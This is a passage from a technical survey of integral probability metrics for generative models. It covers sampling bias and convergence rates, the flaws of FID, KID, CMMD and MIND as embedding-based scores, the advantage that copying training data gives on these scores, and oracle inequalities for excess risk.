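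MMD with a characteristic kernel is zero only when P = Q. The normalised drifting field is also zero when P = Q, but for some kernels it might be zero when P and Q differ. Deng and colleagues rule this out for the Gaussian kernel, where V is proportional to the difference between the gradients of the two smoothed log-densities. For the kernel they use in practice, exp(−‖x − y‖/τ), they have a proof only for Gaussian P and Q.

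Esteban-Casadevall, Carrasco-Pollo and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Gradient Drifting Models*, trace the difficulty to the displacement y − x, which for most kernels does not match the kernel's gradient. Replacing k(x, y)(y − x) with ∇ₓk(x, y) makes V the gradient of the log-ratio of the smoothed densities for any suitable kernel. If the kernel is also characteristic, V = 0 again implies P = Q.

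Drifting also differs from MMD training in more than step size. Stéphanovitch and Aamari (2026), in *Convergence rates for generative drifting flows*, prove that the Gaussian version does not follow the gradient of any smooth functional of the learned distribution, so standard results about gradient descent on a distance do not apply. Even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, drifting with a single Gaussian bandwidth can be extremely slow to correct fine detail. In the worst case over smooth targets, the Kullback–Leibler divergence falls no faster than a power of 1/log t, where t is training time.

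Averaging the field over a continuous range of bandwidths restores exponential convergence, although Stéphanovitch and Aamari prove this only for targets close to a uniform or standard Gaussian distribution. Deng and colleagues combined three bandwidths and obtained an FID of 8.46, compared with 8.67 for the best single bandwidth.

None of these changes rules out copying. The attracting points are training images, so if every batch contained the whole training set, a generator that reproduced it exactly would have a field of zero. Deng and colleagues checked for copying with CLIP, a pretrained network that embeds images. The average cosine similarity between a generated image and its nearest training image was 0.850, compared with 0.890 for real images held out of training. Widespread copying would have raised the average for generated images, but a small number of copies could go unnoticed.

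## How many samples an estimate needs

In practice nobody knows the target distribution P, and the learned distribution Q is available only through a generator's samples. The plug-in estimate is d_F(Pₘ, Qₙ), where Pₘ and Qₙ are the empirical distributions of m points drawn from P and n points drawn from Q. The MMD estimate that includes self-pairs is a plug-in estimate, as is the value of the linear program for the Wasserstein-1 distance.

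### Why the plug-in estimate is too large

For any fixed test function, the difference between the two sample averages is an unbiased estimate of the difference between the two expectations. But the plug-in estimate takes the supremum over test functions after the samples are drawn, which favours functions whose sampling errors widen the gap. The expected plug-in estimate is therefore at least d_F(P, Q) for every function class.

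The bias is easiest to see when P = Q, so the true distance is 0. If we toss a fair coin 100 times, then another 100 times, and score heads as 1 and tails as 0, the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two samples is the absolute difference between their shares of heads. This distance averages about 0.056. Because it is never negative, it doesn't cancel out over many repetitions as signed differences would.

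Hung (2026) warns in *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias* that the bootstrap does not remove this bias. The paper addresses political scientists, who use the Wasserstein-1 distance to compare the opinions of voters and politicians. The bootstrap draws new samples, with replacement, from the two original samples. These already differ by chance, and resampling adds more chance differences. The standard correction doubles the observed distance and subtracts the average bootstrap distance. If the two original samples are identical, the observed distance is 0 but the bootstrap distances are mostly positive, so the "corrected" distance is negative.

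Hung recommends a permutation baseline instead, which pools the two samples, randomly divides the points into groups of the original sizes, and computes the distance between the groups. Repeating the random division many times shows how large the estimate would be if P and Q were equal. This gives a valid test of whether P and Q differ, but not an unbiased estimate of how much. Some researchers split one sample into halves, but this gives a baseline for smaller samples than the ones being compared.

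Hung also notes that the bias grows with the number of dimensions. The study that introduced the distance to political science found an effect of economic development on the match between voters and politicians only when it compared seven issues jointly. Hung suspects that the bias may have inflated this result.

### Fitting random signs

By the triangle inequality, the error of the plug-in estimate is at most d_F(P, Pₘ) + d_F(Q, Qₙ). It is therefore enough to know how far a sample is from its own source. The answer depends on the Rademacher complexity of the function class,

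R_n(F) = E sup over f in F of |(1/n)·Σ σᵢ f(Xᵢ)|,

where X₁, …, Xₙ are the sample and each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of everything else. The signs are pure noise. R_n(F) measures how well the best function in the class can match them, and the bound is

E d_F(P, Pₙ) ≤ 2R_n(F).

Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove a version for two samples. For one sample, the proof has four steps:

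1. Imagine a second sample X′₁, …, X′ₙ from P. For each f, the average E_P f is the expected value of f's average over this second sample.
2. Replace E_P f by the average over the second sample, and take the expectation outside the supremum. This can only increase the result, for the same reason that the plug-in estimate is too large. What remains is the expected supremum of |(1/n)·Σ (f(Xᵢ) − f(X′ᵢ))|.
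3. Swapping Xᵢ and X′ᵢ changes the sign of the i-th term, but not the joint distribution of the samples. So we can multiply each term by σᵢ without changing the expectation.
4. Split the sum into a part with the Xᵢ and a part with the X′ᵢ. Each contributes at most R_n(F), which gives the factor 2.

If F is a single function with values between −1 and 1, that function does not depend on the signs, and R_n(F) is at most 1/√n. When F contains every function with values between −1 and 1, some member matches all the signs at any n distinct points, so R_n(F) = 1 whenever P has a density. The bound is then 2 for every n, which is exact because twice the total variation between such a P and its sample is always 2.

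The bound is on the average value of d_F(P, Pₙ), but the value from a single large sample is usually close to that average. If no test function varies by more than D, replacing one data point changes d_F(P, Pₙ) by at most D/n. Repeated measurements with large samples therefore give similar values, even when all of them are far too high.

### A rate without the dimension

For MMD, the supremum over the unit ball is a norm, so R_n(F) is the expected norm of (1/n)·Σ σᵢk(Xᵢ, ·). Its square is

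(1/n²)·Σ σᵢσⱼk(Xᵢ, Xⱼ), summed over all i and j.

The product σᵢσⱼ averages to zero when i ≠ j, which leaves only the n terms with i = j. So if k(x, x) never exceeds B, then R_n(F) ≤ √(B/n). For the Gaussian kernel, B = 1, and the expected MMD between a sample and its source is at most 2/√n, regardless of the number of coordinates. Computing the expected squared MMD directly, without random signs, removes the factor 2. The cubic kernel is unbounded, but the same argument works if k(X, X) has a finite average.

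Sriperumbudur and colleagues checked this in simulations with up to about 900 points per sample. In one of them, P and Q were Gaussians in 5 to 100 dimensions whose means differed by 1 in every coordinate. The error curves for 25, 50 and 100 dimensions coincided. By their formula, however, the true MMD in 25 dimensions is only about 0.00006, because a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 gives almost every pair of points a similarity near zero. The plug-in estimate from two samples of 900 is about 0.047, nearly all of which comes from pairing each point with itself. The absolute error does not depend on the dimension, but the true distance can shrink until it is much smaller than the error.

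### Lipschitz and Hölder rates

Sampling error in the Wasserstein-1 distance depends on the dimension. Let P be uniform on the d-dimensional unit cube. Balls of radius r around n data points cover a volume of at most a constant times nr^d. If r is a small enough multiple of n^(−1/d), most of the cube lies outside the balls, and the probability there has to move further than r to reach a data point. The distance between P and the sample is therefore at least of order n^(−1/d).

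*Empirical Measures* (Kloeckner, 2020) derives an explicit lower bound from this argument. For d = 20 and n = 50,000, the distance is at least 0.67 wherever the points are placed. For comparison, two random points in this cube are typically about 1.8 apart.

A matching upper bound comes from comparing the sample with P at several scales. Divide the cube into cells of side r, of which there are r^(−d). The share of the sample in each cell differs a little from the cell's probability, and these differences add up to at most about √(r^(−d)/n). Moving probability between neighbouring cells costs about r, so errors at this scale contribute about

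r·√(r^(−d)/n) = r^(1 − d/2)/√n.

Now let r be 1, ½, ¼ and so on, down to n^(−1/d), where each cell contains about one data point. If d = 1, the contributions shrink as r does, so the largest scale dominates and the total is about n^(−1/2). If d is at least 3, they grow, the finest scale dominates, and the total is about n^(−1/d). At d = 2 every scale contributes equally, which adds a factor of log n. (For the uniform distribution on a square, the exact rate is slightly better, √(log n/n).)

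The same calculation gives the rates for a Hölder ball of order α. At scale r, such a function has only about r^α of variation that coarser scales do not already capture, so r^α replaces the first factor r. The contribution becomes r^(α − d/2)/√n, and the rates are:

- n^(−α/d) if α is below d/2
- log n/√n if α equals d/2
- n^(−1/2) if α is above d/2.

Kloeckner proves the upper bounds for whole-number orders by breaking each test function into wavelets, which are small waves of different sizes and positions. The estimate thus achieves the MMD rate if the test functions have enough derivatives. This requires an order above 10 in 20 dimensions and above 1,024 in 2,048 dimensions.

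The table shows the rate factors for 50,000 points. They leave out constants, which depend on the class and the dimension, so they show how quickly the error falls rather than how large it is.

| Test functions | Rate | Factor at n = 50,000 | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded kernel (MMD), any d | n^(−1/2) | 0.0045 | 4 times as much |
| Hölder, order above 10, d = 20 | n^(−1/2) | 0.0045 | 4 times |
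| Hölder, order 5, d = 20 | n^(−1/4) | 0.067 | 16 times |
| Hölder, order 2, d = 20 | n^(−1/10) | 0.34 | 1,024 times |
| 1-Lipschitz, d = 20 | n^(−1/20) | 0.58 | About a million times |
| 1-Lipschitz, d = 2,048 | n^(−1/2,048) | 0.99 | More than 10^616 times |

In 20 dimensions, halving the Wasserstein-1 error of an estimate from 50,000 images takes about 52 billion images. Common image scores use embeddings with 2,048 dimensions, where an estimate from 50,000 points is barely more accurate than an estimate from one.

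### When the data have fewer dimensions

Empty cells contribute nothing to the calculation above, in which we counted every cell in the cube. If the data lie on a curved surface of dimension s, only about r^(−s) cells contain any probability, so s replaces d throughout the calculation.

Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, prove this in general for data in a bounded region. They count how many balls of diameter ε are needed to cover the data, ignoring a small fraction of the probability that shrinks with ε. If this number grows like ε^(−s) as ε falls, with s greater than 2, the Wasserstein-1 error falls like n^(−1/s), up to an arbitrarily small change in the exponent. This rate is the best possible if the probability is spread over the whole surface rather than concentrated on a smaller part of it. Staudt and Hundrieser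 (2025), in *Convergence of Empirical Optimal Transport in Unbounded Settings*, extend such rates to unbounded data whose tails are light enough for certain moments to be finite.

With s = 5, the factor at 50,000 points is 0.11, whether the images have a thousand pixels or a million. A smooth generator with 100 noise coordinates produces outputs with s of at most 100, but at s = 100 the factor is still 0.90.

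Real data usually lie near a surface rather than exactly on it. Weed and Bach show that if every point is within ε of an s-dimensional set, and distances are scaled so that the whole region has diameter 1, the fast rate holds until n reaches about (3ε)^(−s). For s = 5, that is about 41 million points when ε = 0.01 and about 13,000 when ε = 0.05. With larger samples, the noise around the set starts to affect the rate, which eventually slows to n^(−1/d) if the noise fills all d dimensions. The constant in this theorem is about 60 for s = 5, so at these sample sizes the theorem describes how the error scales but gives no useful limit on its size.

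The rate can also be used to measure s. In *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation Using Wasserstein Distances*, Block, Jia and colleagues (2021) compute the distance between two independent samples from the same source, then repeat this with larger samples. If doubling the sample size reduces the distance by 13 per cent, then s is about 5, because 2^(−1/5) = 0.87. They tested this on MNIST images of the digit 7, with samples of 32 to 2,048. On logarithmic axes, the distances should fall along a straight line once the asymptotic rate applies. With ordinary pixel distances they did not, so even for a single digit, 2,048 images were too few for the rate to describe the ordinary Wasserstein-1 distance. The line was much straighter when they measured distance along the data surface, which they approximated by steps between neighbouring images.

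They prove that s also replaces d in the Hölder rates, except in the borderline case. *On the Statistical Properties of Generative Adversarial Models* (Chakraborty and Bartlett, 2024) uses such rates to bound the risk of GANs and describes the low dimension of natural images as a hypothesis.

### Computing the estimates

The two distances also differ in how much computation they need. *Statistical optimal transport* explains that when both samples have n points, some optimal transport plan is a one-to-one matching, because the linear program always has a solution at a corner of the set of allowed plans and every corner is a matching. Computing the Wasserstein-1 distance therefore means finding the pairing with the smallest average distance. In one dimension, sorting both samples and pairing them in order is enough. In higher dimensions, standard exact algorithms take roughly n³ time in the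 worst case. For 50,000 points per sample, this is on the order of 10^14 steps, and the table of distances between the samples has 2.5 billion entries.

MMD needs about 5 billion kernel values for the same samples, but a computer only has to add each one to a running total and can then discard it. For both distances, the number of coordinates affects only the time needed to compare pairs of points. Large Wasserstein-1 problems usually call for an approximation. For example, Block and colleagues used the Sinkhorn algorithm, which solves a smoothed version of the transport problem.

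### Sensitivity against sampling error

A richer class detects more differences, but its Rademacher complexity is at least as large, so measuring them usually takes more data. For a critic with p parameters, the covering argument gives a sampling error of about √(p/n), ignoring logarithms. As n grows, this error falls at the same rate as the error for MMD.

Whether a richer class is worth the extra samples depends on the dimension and on the size of the difference one wants to detect. For example, if the uniform distribution on the 20-dimensional cube is shifted by 0.1 along one axis, the true Wasserstein-1 distance is 0.1, but by Kloeckner's lower bound the plug-in estimate from 50,000 points per sample averages at least 0.67. A permutation test might still detect the shift, since the estimate varies little from sample to sample, but the estimate is useless for measuring the size of the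 shift. The Gaussian MMD with σ = 1.8 between the two distributions is about 0.042, roughly ten times the typical MMD of about 0.004 between two samples of this size from the same distribution.

In one dimension, however, the Wasserstein-1 distance can detect a difference that MMD misses at the same sample size. For example, the MMD with σ = 1 between the standard normal distribution and its copy with ripples of frequency 5 is about 0.008. With 5,000 points per sample, sampling error alone produces an MMD of about 0.013, which hides the ripples. The Wasserstein-1 distance between the two distributions is about 0.13, five times the 0.026 that sampling error produces.

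## Scoring trained generators with embedding distances

The distances that train a generator can also score it afterwards. For images, the usual evaluation has three steps, which Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, describe in general form:

1. Draw noise vectors and turn them into images with the trained generator.
2. Pass these images, and a set of real reference images, through a pretrained network whose weights stay fixed. The network turns each image into an embedding.
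3. Compute a distance between the two sets of embeddings.

Scoring with embedding distances needs only samples, so it works the same way for GANs, VAEs and diffusion models. Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka (2026), in *Generative Models and Statistical Validation*, note that neither GANs nor VAEs are suitable for exact density estimation, so likelihood cannot serve as a common score.

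The usual network is Inception-v3, which was trained to classify about a million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Its embeddings have 2,048 coordinates. If ψ is the network and f is a test function on embeddings, then f(ψ(x)) is a test function on images. An IPM between distributions of embeddings is therefore also an IPM between distributions of images, but its function class contains only functions that depend on the image only through ψ(x). If two images have the same embedding, replacing one with the other does not change any such score.

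A score can mislead because the embedding leaves out something that matters, because the distance responds weakly to a difference that the embeddings contain, or because the sample is too small. More samples reduce sampling error and can sometimes make up for a weak response, but they cannot restore what the embedding leaves out.

### FID and why it is not an IPM

FID fits a Gaussian to each set of embeddings. If the means are μ_P and μ_Q and the covariance matrices are Σ_P and Σ_Q, then

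FID = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + tr(Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2(Σ_PΣ_Q)^(1/2)).

The FID is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the two Gaussians, which is the smallest average squared distance that any transport plan between them can achieve. For embeddings with a single coordinate, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the real embeddings have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generated ones have mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.6, the FID is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25.

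Unlike every IPM, FID violates the triangle inequality. For example, the FID between point masses at 0 and 2, which are Gaussians with zero variance, is 4, but the FIDs from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 1 + 1 = 2.

The square root of FID satisfies the triangle inequality but is not an IPM. If we replace a fraction t of P with Q, the average of every test function moves a fraction t of the way from its value under P to its value under Q. An IPM between P and the mixture is therefore t·d_F(P, Q). Let P be a point mass at 0 and Q a point mass at 1. The mixture has mean t and variance t(1 − t), so its FID from P is t² + t(1 − t) = t, and the square root is √t. With t = 0.01, the square root is 0.1, which is a tenth of the distance from P to Q, whereas an IPM would give a hundredth.

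### KID and CMMD

KID is the squared MMD between the Inception embeddings of real and generated images, with the kernel (1 + x·y/d)³, where d = 2,048, so it compares means, second moments and third moments.

Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, changed both the network and the kernel. Their score, CMMD, is the squared MMD between CLIP embeddings with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 10, multiplied by 1,000 to make it easier to read. CLIP was trained to match 400 million images with their captions, so its training images are far more varied than Inception's. KID and CMMD are both squares of IPMs, and squaring changes a score's scale but not how it ranks models.

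The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, so CMMD is zero only if the two distributions of embeddings are the same. But a bandwidth of 10 may be very wide compared with the distances between embeddings. If the embeddings are first scaled to length 1, as is common with CLIP, no two are more than 2 apart. The wide-bandwidth approximation then applies, and CMMD is close to 10 times the squared distance between the mean embeddings. Other differences between the distributions still affect CMMD, but only slightly.

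### Errors from the sample size

Bińkowski and colleagues proposed KID in 2018, and much of their argument for it concerned bias in the estimates. They compared the training and test images of CIFAR-10, which come from the same source, so an accurate score should be about zero. The KID estimate was essentially zero with 2,000 images, while the FID estimate was still about 8.1 with 10,000 images and was falling as more were added.

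KID has the same simple unbiased estimator as any squared MMD, and FID has none at any sample size. A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose a generator outputs 1 with probability t and 0 otherwise. The probability of any particular sequence of n outputs is a product of factors t and 1 − t, so the expected value of anything we compute from those outputs is a polynomial in t. The FID from a reference with mean m and standard deviation s is

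(m − t)² + (s − √(t(1 − t)))².

Expanding this leaves the term −2s√(t(1 − t)), which is not a polynomial in t, so no estimator can be unbiased for every t. The squared MMD is a polynomial of degree two in t, so it has an unbiased estimator.

The bias differs between models, so it can change their ranking. Bińkowski and colleagues constructed an example in 2,048 dimensions where FID estimates from 50,000 samples reliably put two models in the wrong order. The estimates varied little between sets of samples, so a small error bar would have given false confidence in the ranking.

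Better estimators have since weakened this case against FID. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, prove that for Gaussian embeddings the bias of the usual estimate can be of order d²/n. But for large n it is close to a/n, where a is unknown but fixed, and two estimates at different sample sizes can cancel it. One splits N images into groups of N/3 and 2N/3 and computes

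2·FID(2N/3 images) − FID(N/3 images).

Suppose the true FID is 5, a is 30,000 and N is 30,000. The smaller group gives 8 on average and the larger one 6.5, so the combined estimate averages 2·6.5 − 8 = 5. This is a simple version of FID∞, an estimator from 2020. Chen and colleagues extend it to cancel the term in 1/n² as well. They tested seven ImageNet generators, measuring accuracy against estimates from 300,000 images. With 10,000 images, the extended version was about as accurate as FID∞ with 50,000. Some bias necessarily remains, but much less. Most published FIDs still come from the usual estimate, so they can be compared only when the sample sizes match.

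Berthet and colleagues avoid estimating a covariance matrix altogether. Their score, MIND, uses slicing, which replaces one comparison in 2,048 dimensions with many comparisons in one dimension:

1. Pick a random direction u, a vector of length 1, and replace every embedding x by the single number u·x.
2. Sort the numbers from the generated images, sort those from the reference images, and pair them in order.
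3. Average the squared differences within the pairs.
4. Repeat for 100 to 1,000 directions, average the results, and multiply by 3d, about 6,000, which makes the values similar in size to FIDs.

Suppose the projections onto one direction are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 for generated images and 0.5, 0.1 and 1.3 for real ones. Sorting both sets gives the pairs (0.2, 0.1), (0.4, 0.5) and (0.9, 1.3). The squared Wasserstein-2 distance in that direction is the average squared difference, (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.16)/3 = 0.06. Since each comparison is one-dimensional, the slow n^(−1/d) rate does not apply. If two distributions differ, their projections differ in some directions, so the average over all directions is zero only when the distributions are equal.

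MIND is not an IPM. It averages squared distances, so, like FID, it fails the triangle inequality on three equally spaced point masses. Averaging Wasserstein-1 distances over the directions would give an IPM, because we could choose the best 1-Lipschitz function of u·x separately for each direction u, and the average of these functions would be a single test function on the embeddings.

On 64×64 ImageNet images, MIND needed 5,000 samples to separate a diffusion model's output from real images, while FID needed more than 10,000. During training, MIND from 5,000 samples also correlated closely with FID from 50,000. Slicing may not fully explain these results, though, because a Gaussian-kernel MMD ranked five stages of training about as well as MIND and matched it at 5,000 samples on three tests with altered data, such as blurred images. MIND's clearer advantage over MMD is that sorting takes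 far less time and memory than comparing all pairs.

### Errors from the function class

An unbiased estimate can still be nearly useless for detecting a particular difference. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski's tests on shifted and rotated music and audio embeddings, with 780 embeddings per sample, included the Gaussian kernel with the median bandwidth, the default in an audio score called KAD. They ran the same tests on image embeddings and with KID's cubic kernel. They also tested a contraction, which pulls every point towards the mean and had the same size as the shift when measured by Wasserstein-2 distance. The rotation preserves the mean and the total variance but changes how the coordinates vary together. In each run, a permutation test at the 5 per cent level decided whether the distance was larger than chance would explain.

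| Change to the second sample | Gaussian kernel, median bandwidth (KAD) | Cubic kernel (KID) |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of the mean | Detected in 20 of 20 runs | 20 of 20 |
| Rotation about the mean | At most 4 of 20 | At most 4 of 20 |
| Contraction | 20 of 20 | At most 6 of 20 |

More data helped the Gaussian kernel much more than the cubic kernel. On Inception embeddings of CIFAR-10, the Gaussian kernel detected the rotation in every run with 10,000 or more embeddings per sample. The cubic kernel detected it in 2 of 10 runs at 10,000 and in 2 of 5 at 20,000, too few runs to show a trend.

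Changing the kernel also helped, but the best choice depended on the embedding. A narrower Gaussian kernel was enough for music and audio, but on the CIFAR-10 embeddings the best single bandwidth detected the rotation in only 26 of 50 runs. An exponential kernel that uses the sum of absolute coordinate differences instead of straight-line distance detected it in 20 of 20. The MMDAgg test, which combines many kernels, detected it in at least 18 of 20 runs for every embedding but took about 16 times as much computing time as a single kernel.

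FID's formula was better at detecting the rotation than KID's kernel. Used as the statistic in a permutation test, it detected the rotation in every run on one of the music embeddings and one of the audio embeddings. Its bias mattered little there, because the test compares the observed value with values from relabelled samples of the same size, which have a similar bias.

These rotations are artificial, and real generators may fail in other ways. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski also compared real models with their data in twelve combinations of model and embedding. Every kernel setting detected a difference in all twelve, except the narrow Gaussian, which missed one. The default kernels are therefore usually good enough to tell a generator from real data. The choice of kernel matters more when samples are small or two models are close.

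FID has a problem that no sample size can solve, because it is zero for any two distributions with the same mean and covariance. Chen tested this with actual images. Starting from noise, an optimiser adjusted the pixels of 512 images until their Inception embeddings matched the mean and covariance of an ImageNet reference set. The results still looked like noise. Their FID was 24.7, while 512 real images that were not in the reference set got 58.6. (Both values are high because 512 images are far too few for 2,048 dimensions.)

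KID did not distinguish the noise from the real images either. Its estimates were −0.000052 for the noise and 0.0000086 for the real images, both essentially zero. Matching the mean and covariance removes the first two terms of the squared MMD, and the remaining term, which compares third moments, has a very small weight.

The optimiser worked directly against the reference set used for scoring, which ordinary training does not do. The experiment therefore shows that unrecognisable images can have a low FID or KID, but not that this is common. Berthet and colleagues tried a related attack that started from 4,096 copies of one image and made changes too small to notice. It cut FID to 11 per cent of its original value, a Gaussian-kernel MMD to 12 per cent, and MIND, the most resistant of the three, to 31 per cent.

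Chen also checked whether the scores rise as a defect gets worse. Each of 100 trials compared a mild and a severe version of the same change, using 200 embeddings per sample, each reduced to 128 coordinates. For shifts of the mean, FID ordered 98 per cent of the pairs correctly and KID ordered all of them correctly. For four changes that left the mean and covariance intact, FID ordered 45 to 55 per cent correctly and KID 48 to 61 per cent, which is little better than guessing. When the change was a loss of diversity, FID ordered only 27 per cent of pairs correctly, so the less diverse sample usually got the better score.

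Neither score says in which direction a generator is wrong. Chen varied the strength of guidance in DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model, and compared 500 generated images with real ones in each of six ImageNet classes. Over the six classes together, FID and KID were both lowest at strength 2 and rose on either side, but for opposite reasons:

| Guidance strength | Precision (share of generated images close to real ones) | Recall (share of real images close to generated ones) |
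|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 to 0.65 | 0.75 on average |
| 8 | As high as 0.89 | As low as 0.025 |

At guidance strength 1 the images were varied but often unrealistic, and at strength 8 they were realistic but had lost nearly all their variety. A developer who sees only a high FID can't tell whether to raise or lower the guidance. In SiT-XL/2, a related model, FID was better at strength 16 than at strength 1 for one class (107.2 against 125.8) and worse for the other five. Chen proposes reporting a signed statistic next to the distance, to show whether the generated images are too spread out or too concentrated. For DiT-XL/2, it indicated too much spread at strength 1 and too little at every higher strength, in all six classes.

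The ordinary scores do track some losses of variety. Chen restricted the noise of a face-generating GAN in steps, reducing its variety each time, and FID and KID rose at every step.

### Errors from the embedding

If the network discards a feature of the images, no kernel can recover it. Jayasumana and colleagues compared two versions of Muse, a text-to-image model that refines each image over several rounds. One version ran every round, and the other stopped early and so produced worse images. Both versions generated images for 1,633 prompts, and three people judged each pair.

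| Version of Muse | Preferred by the raters | CMMD | KID | FID | FID∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 92.5% | 0.721 | 0.0105 | 21.40 | 20.16 |
| Stopped early | 6.9% | 0.951 | 0.0080 | 18.42 | 17.19 |

Lower scores are better, so only CMMD matched the raters' preference. Sample-size bias does not seem to be the cause, since FID∞ and KID largely avoid it and were wrong too. The Inception embedding is the obvious candidate, but CMMD changes both the network and the kernel, so this comparison can't separate their effects. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, and every early-stopped version that Jayasumana and colleagues tried had a better FID than the full one.

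Inception was trained to recognise ImageNet classes, so a generator can lower its FID by producing features typical of those classes without making better pictures. *BRICS* (2023) discusses this problem and reports a likely example. Of the methods it compares, Projected GAN had the best FID but the worst score when CLIP embeddings replaced Inception's.

CLIP does not suit every task either. *M3-Score* (2026), which deals with generated medical scans, points out that CLIP was trained on natural images and lacks the specialist knowledge to judge anatomy or signs of disease.

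The embedding should also be independent of the generator. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) tests a new sampling method on several image generators. One of them, SeFi-Image, works in a space built on features from the DINOv2 network. The new method had the best DINOv2 distance in all nine settings and the best CMMD in eight. The exception was SeFi-Image on one dataset, where the new method had a CMMD of 0.602 and two other methods had 0.559 and 0.579. The paper treats CMMD as the more independent score for that generator.

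### Held-out data and the advantage of copying

The reference images should not be the ones the generator trained on, because a program that only replays its training set would otherwise get a nearly perfect score. The standard precaution is to set some real images aside before training and use them only for evaluation. Some papers do this for only some of their scores. For example, *Scaling Quantum Machine Learning without Tricks* (2026) computes MMD on held-out images but FID on the training images, in order to have 10,000 reference images.

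Held-out images alone do not take away the advantage of copying. Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2019), in *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, compared a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 with the training set itself, as if the training images were a generator's output:

| Score (lower is better) | GAN | Copy of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| FID against training images | 38.6 | 0.51 |
| FID against held-out images | 38.6 | 5.63 |
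| Neural-net distance to training images | 12.8 | 0.00017 |
| Neural-net distance to held-out images | 12.9 | 14.7 |

The copy of the training set has a far better held-out FID than the GAN because the training images are themselves a sample from the target distribution. On ImageNet at 32 by 32 pixels, memorising only 1,024 of the training images was enough to beat a well-trained GAN on FID.

Gulrajani and colleagues attribute this to the small number of samples needed to estimate the score. Suppose a generator stores 10 million real images and outputs them at random. A sample of 1,000 outputs will usually contain no repeats, so it looks just like a fresh sample of real images. Any distance that can be estimated accurately from 1,000 outputs must therefore be almost the same for this generator as for the target distribution. KID and MIND take little compute because they can be estimated from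 small samples, but this also limits how much they can penalise copying.

They propose a score that needs a very large sample from the generator. They train a new critic to tell generated images from held-out ones, using the gradient-penalty objective of a Wasserstein GAN, and report the gap between the critic's average outputs on the two sets. The critic sees about 25 million generated images. A generator that copies 50,000 training images repeats each one about 500 times, so a large enough critic can learn to recognise them. In the table, the GAN then scores better than the copying generator. On the small ImageNet images, a copying generator would need to memorise more than a million images to beat a GAN.

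They suggest calling a generator useful only if it is closer to the target distribution than its own training set is. In symbols, this means D(P, Q) < D(P, Pₙ), where D is the chosen distance. Whether a generator passes depends heavily on D, and a neural-net distance has several drawbacks:

- It may favour GANs, whose training uses a similar critic. In a further test, a GAN scored 12.97 and the copied training set 14.62, but a VAE scored 18.11 and PixelCNN++, a model that generates one pixel at a time, 16.17.
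- The result depends on the critic's architecture and training, so different groups can compare scores only if they use the same code.
- A critic that can memorise generated images can also memorise a small held-out set, which biases the score. For 64 GANs, scores based on 10,000 held-out images did correlate strongly with scores based on 1.29 million, so the rankings may survive this bias.

### What a reported score should state

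An FID of 8 means little by itself. To interpret it, a reader needs to know:

- **The embedding:** which network produced it, and how the images were resized. Resizing and compression alone can change FID noticeably.
- **The distance:** the formula or kernel, with its bandwidth and any scaling factor, and whether the estimate corrects for bias.
- **The samples:** how many generated and how many reference images went into it, and whether the generator trained on the reference images.
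- **The generator's settings,** such as guidance strength and the number of denoising steps. With Chen's samples of 200 images, going from 5 to 25 steps lowered the FID of a CIFAR-10 diffusion model from 173.6 to 130.8.
- **A baseline:** the same score between two separate sets of real images of the same size. In that experiment it was 121.0, so most of the 130.8 came from the small sample rather than from the model.

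Radzikowski and Modrzejewski also recommend stating which changes the chosen kernel can detect at the given sample size, which can be tested by altering real embeddings in known ways, as they did. They recommend a separate test for copied training images, with its own held-out data and threshold, and warn that finding no copies does not prove there are none.

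## Excess risk measured by an integral probability metric

As in supervised learning, definitions of excess risk that use an IPM differ in which model they take as the best.

Chakraborty and Bartlett define the excess risk of a GAN as the distance d_F(P, Q̂) between the target P and the learned distribution Q̂. The best possible model is P itself, at distance zero, so there is nothing to subtract. This matches the convention in supervised learning that measures excess risk against the lowest risk over all possible predictors. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) also follow that convention in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*.

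The second definition compares the trained generator only with the other generators in its class, for example all networks of a given size. Schreuder, Brunel and Dalalyan (2020), in *Statistical guarantees for generative models without domination*, call the whole distance the risk, and they bound the difference between it and the smallest risk in the class. If Q* is the distribution of the best generator in the class, then

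d_F(P, Q̂) = [d_F(P, Q̂) − d_F(P, Q*)] + d_F(P, Q*).

The left side is the excess risk in the first sense, and the square bracket is the excess risk in the second. They differ by the last term, the approximation error, which depends on the class but not on the training data. A very poor generator can have zero excess risk in the second sense if its class contains nothing better, so the first definition is the right one for judging samples. The second isolates the error that comes from learning from finite data.

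### The oracle inequality

Suppose training finds the generator whose distribution Q̂ is closest to the empirical distribution Pₙ. We would rather have the one closest to P, but P is unknown. Three steps bound the cost of using Pₙ instead:

1. By the triangle inequality, d_F(P, Q̂) ≤ d_F(P, Pₙ) + d_F(Pₙ, Q̂).
2. Training chose Q̂ to be closest to Pₙ, so d_F(Pₙ, Q̂) ≤ d_F(Pₙ, Q*).
3. By the triangle inequality again, d_F(Pₙ, Q*) ≤ d_F(Pₙ, P) + d_F(P, Q*).

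Together they give

d_F(P, Q̂) ≤ d_F(P, Q*) + 2·d_F(P, Pₙ).

Statisticians call this an oracle inequality, because only an oracle who knew P could pick Q*. It holds for every sample and every IPM, but the proof fails for the Kullback–Leibler divergence and for FID, which violate the triangle inequality.

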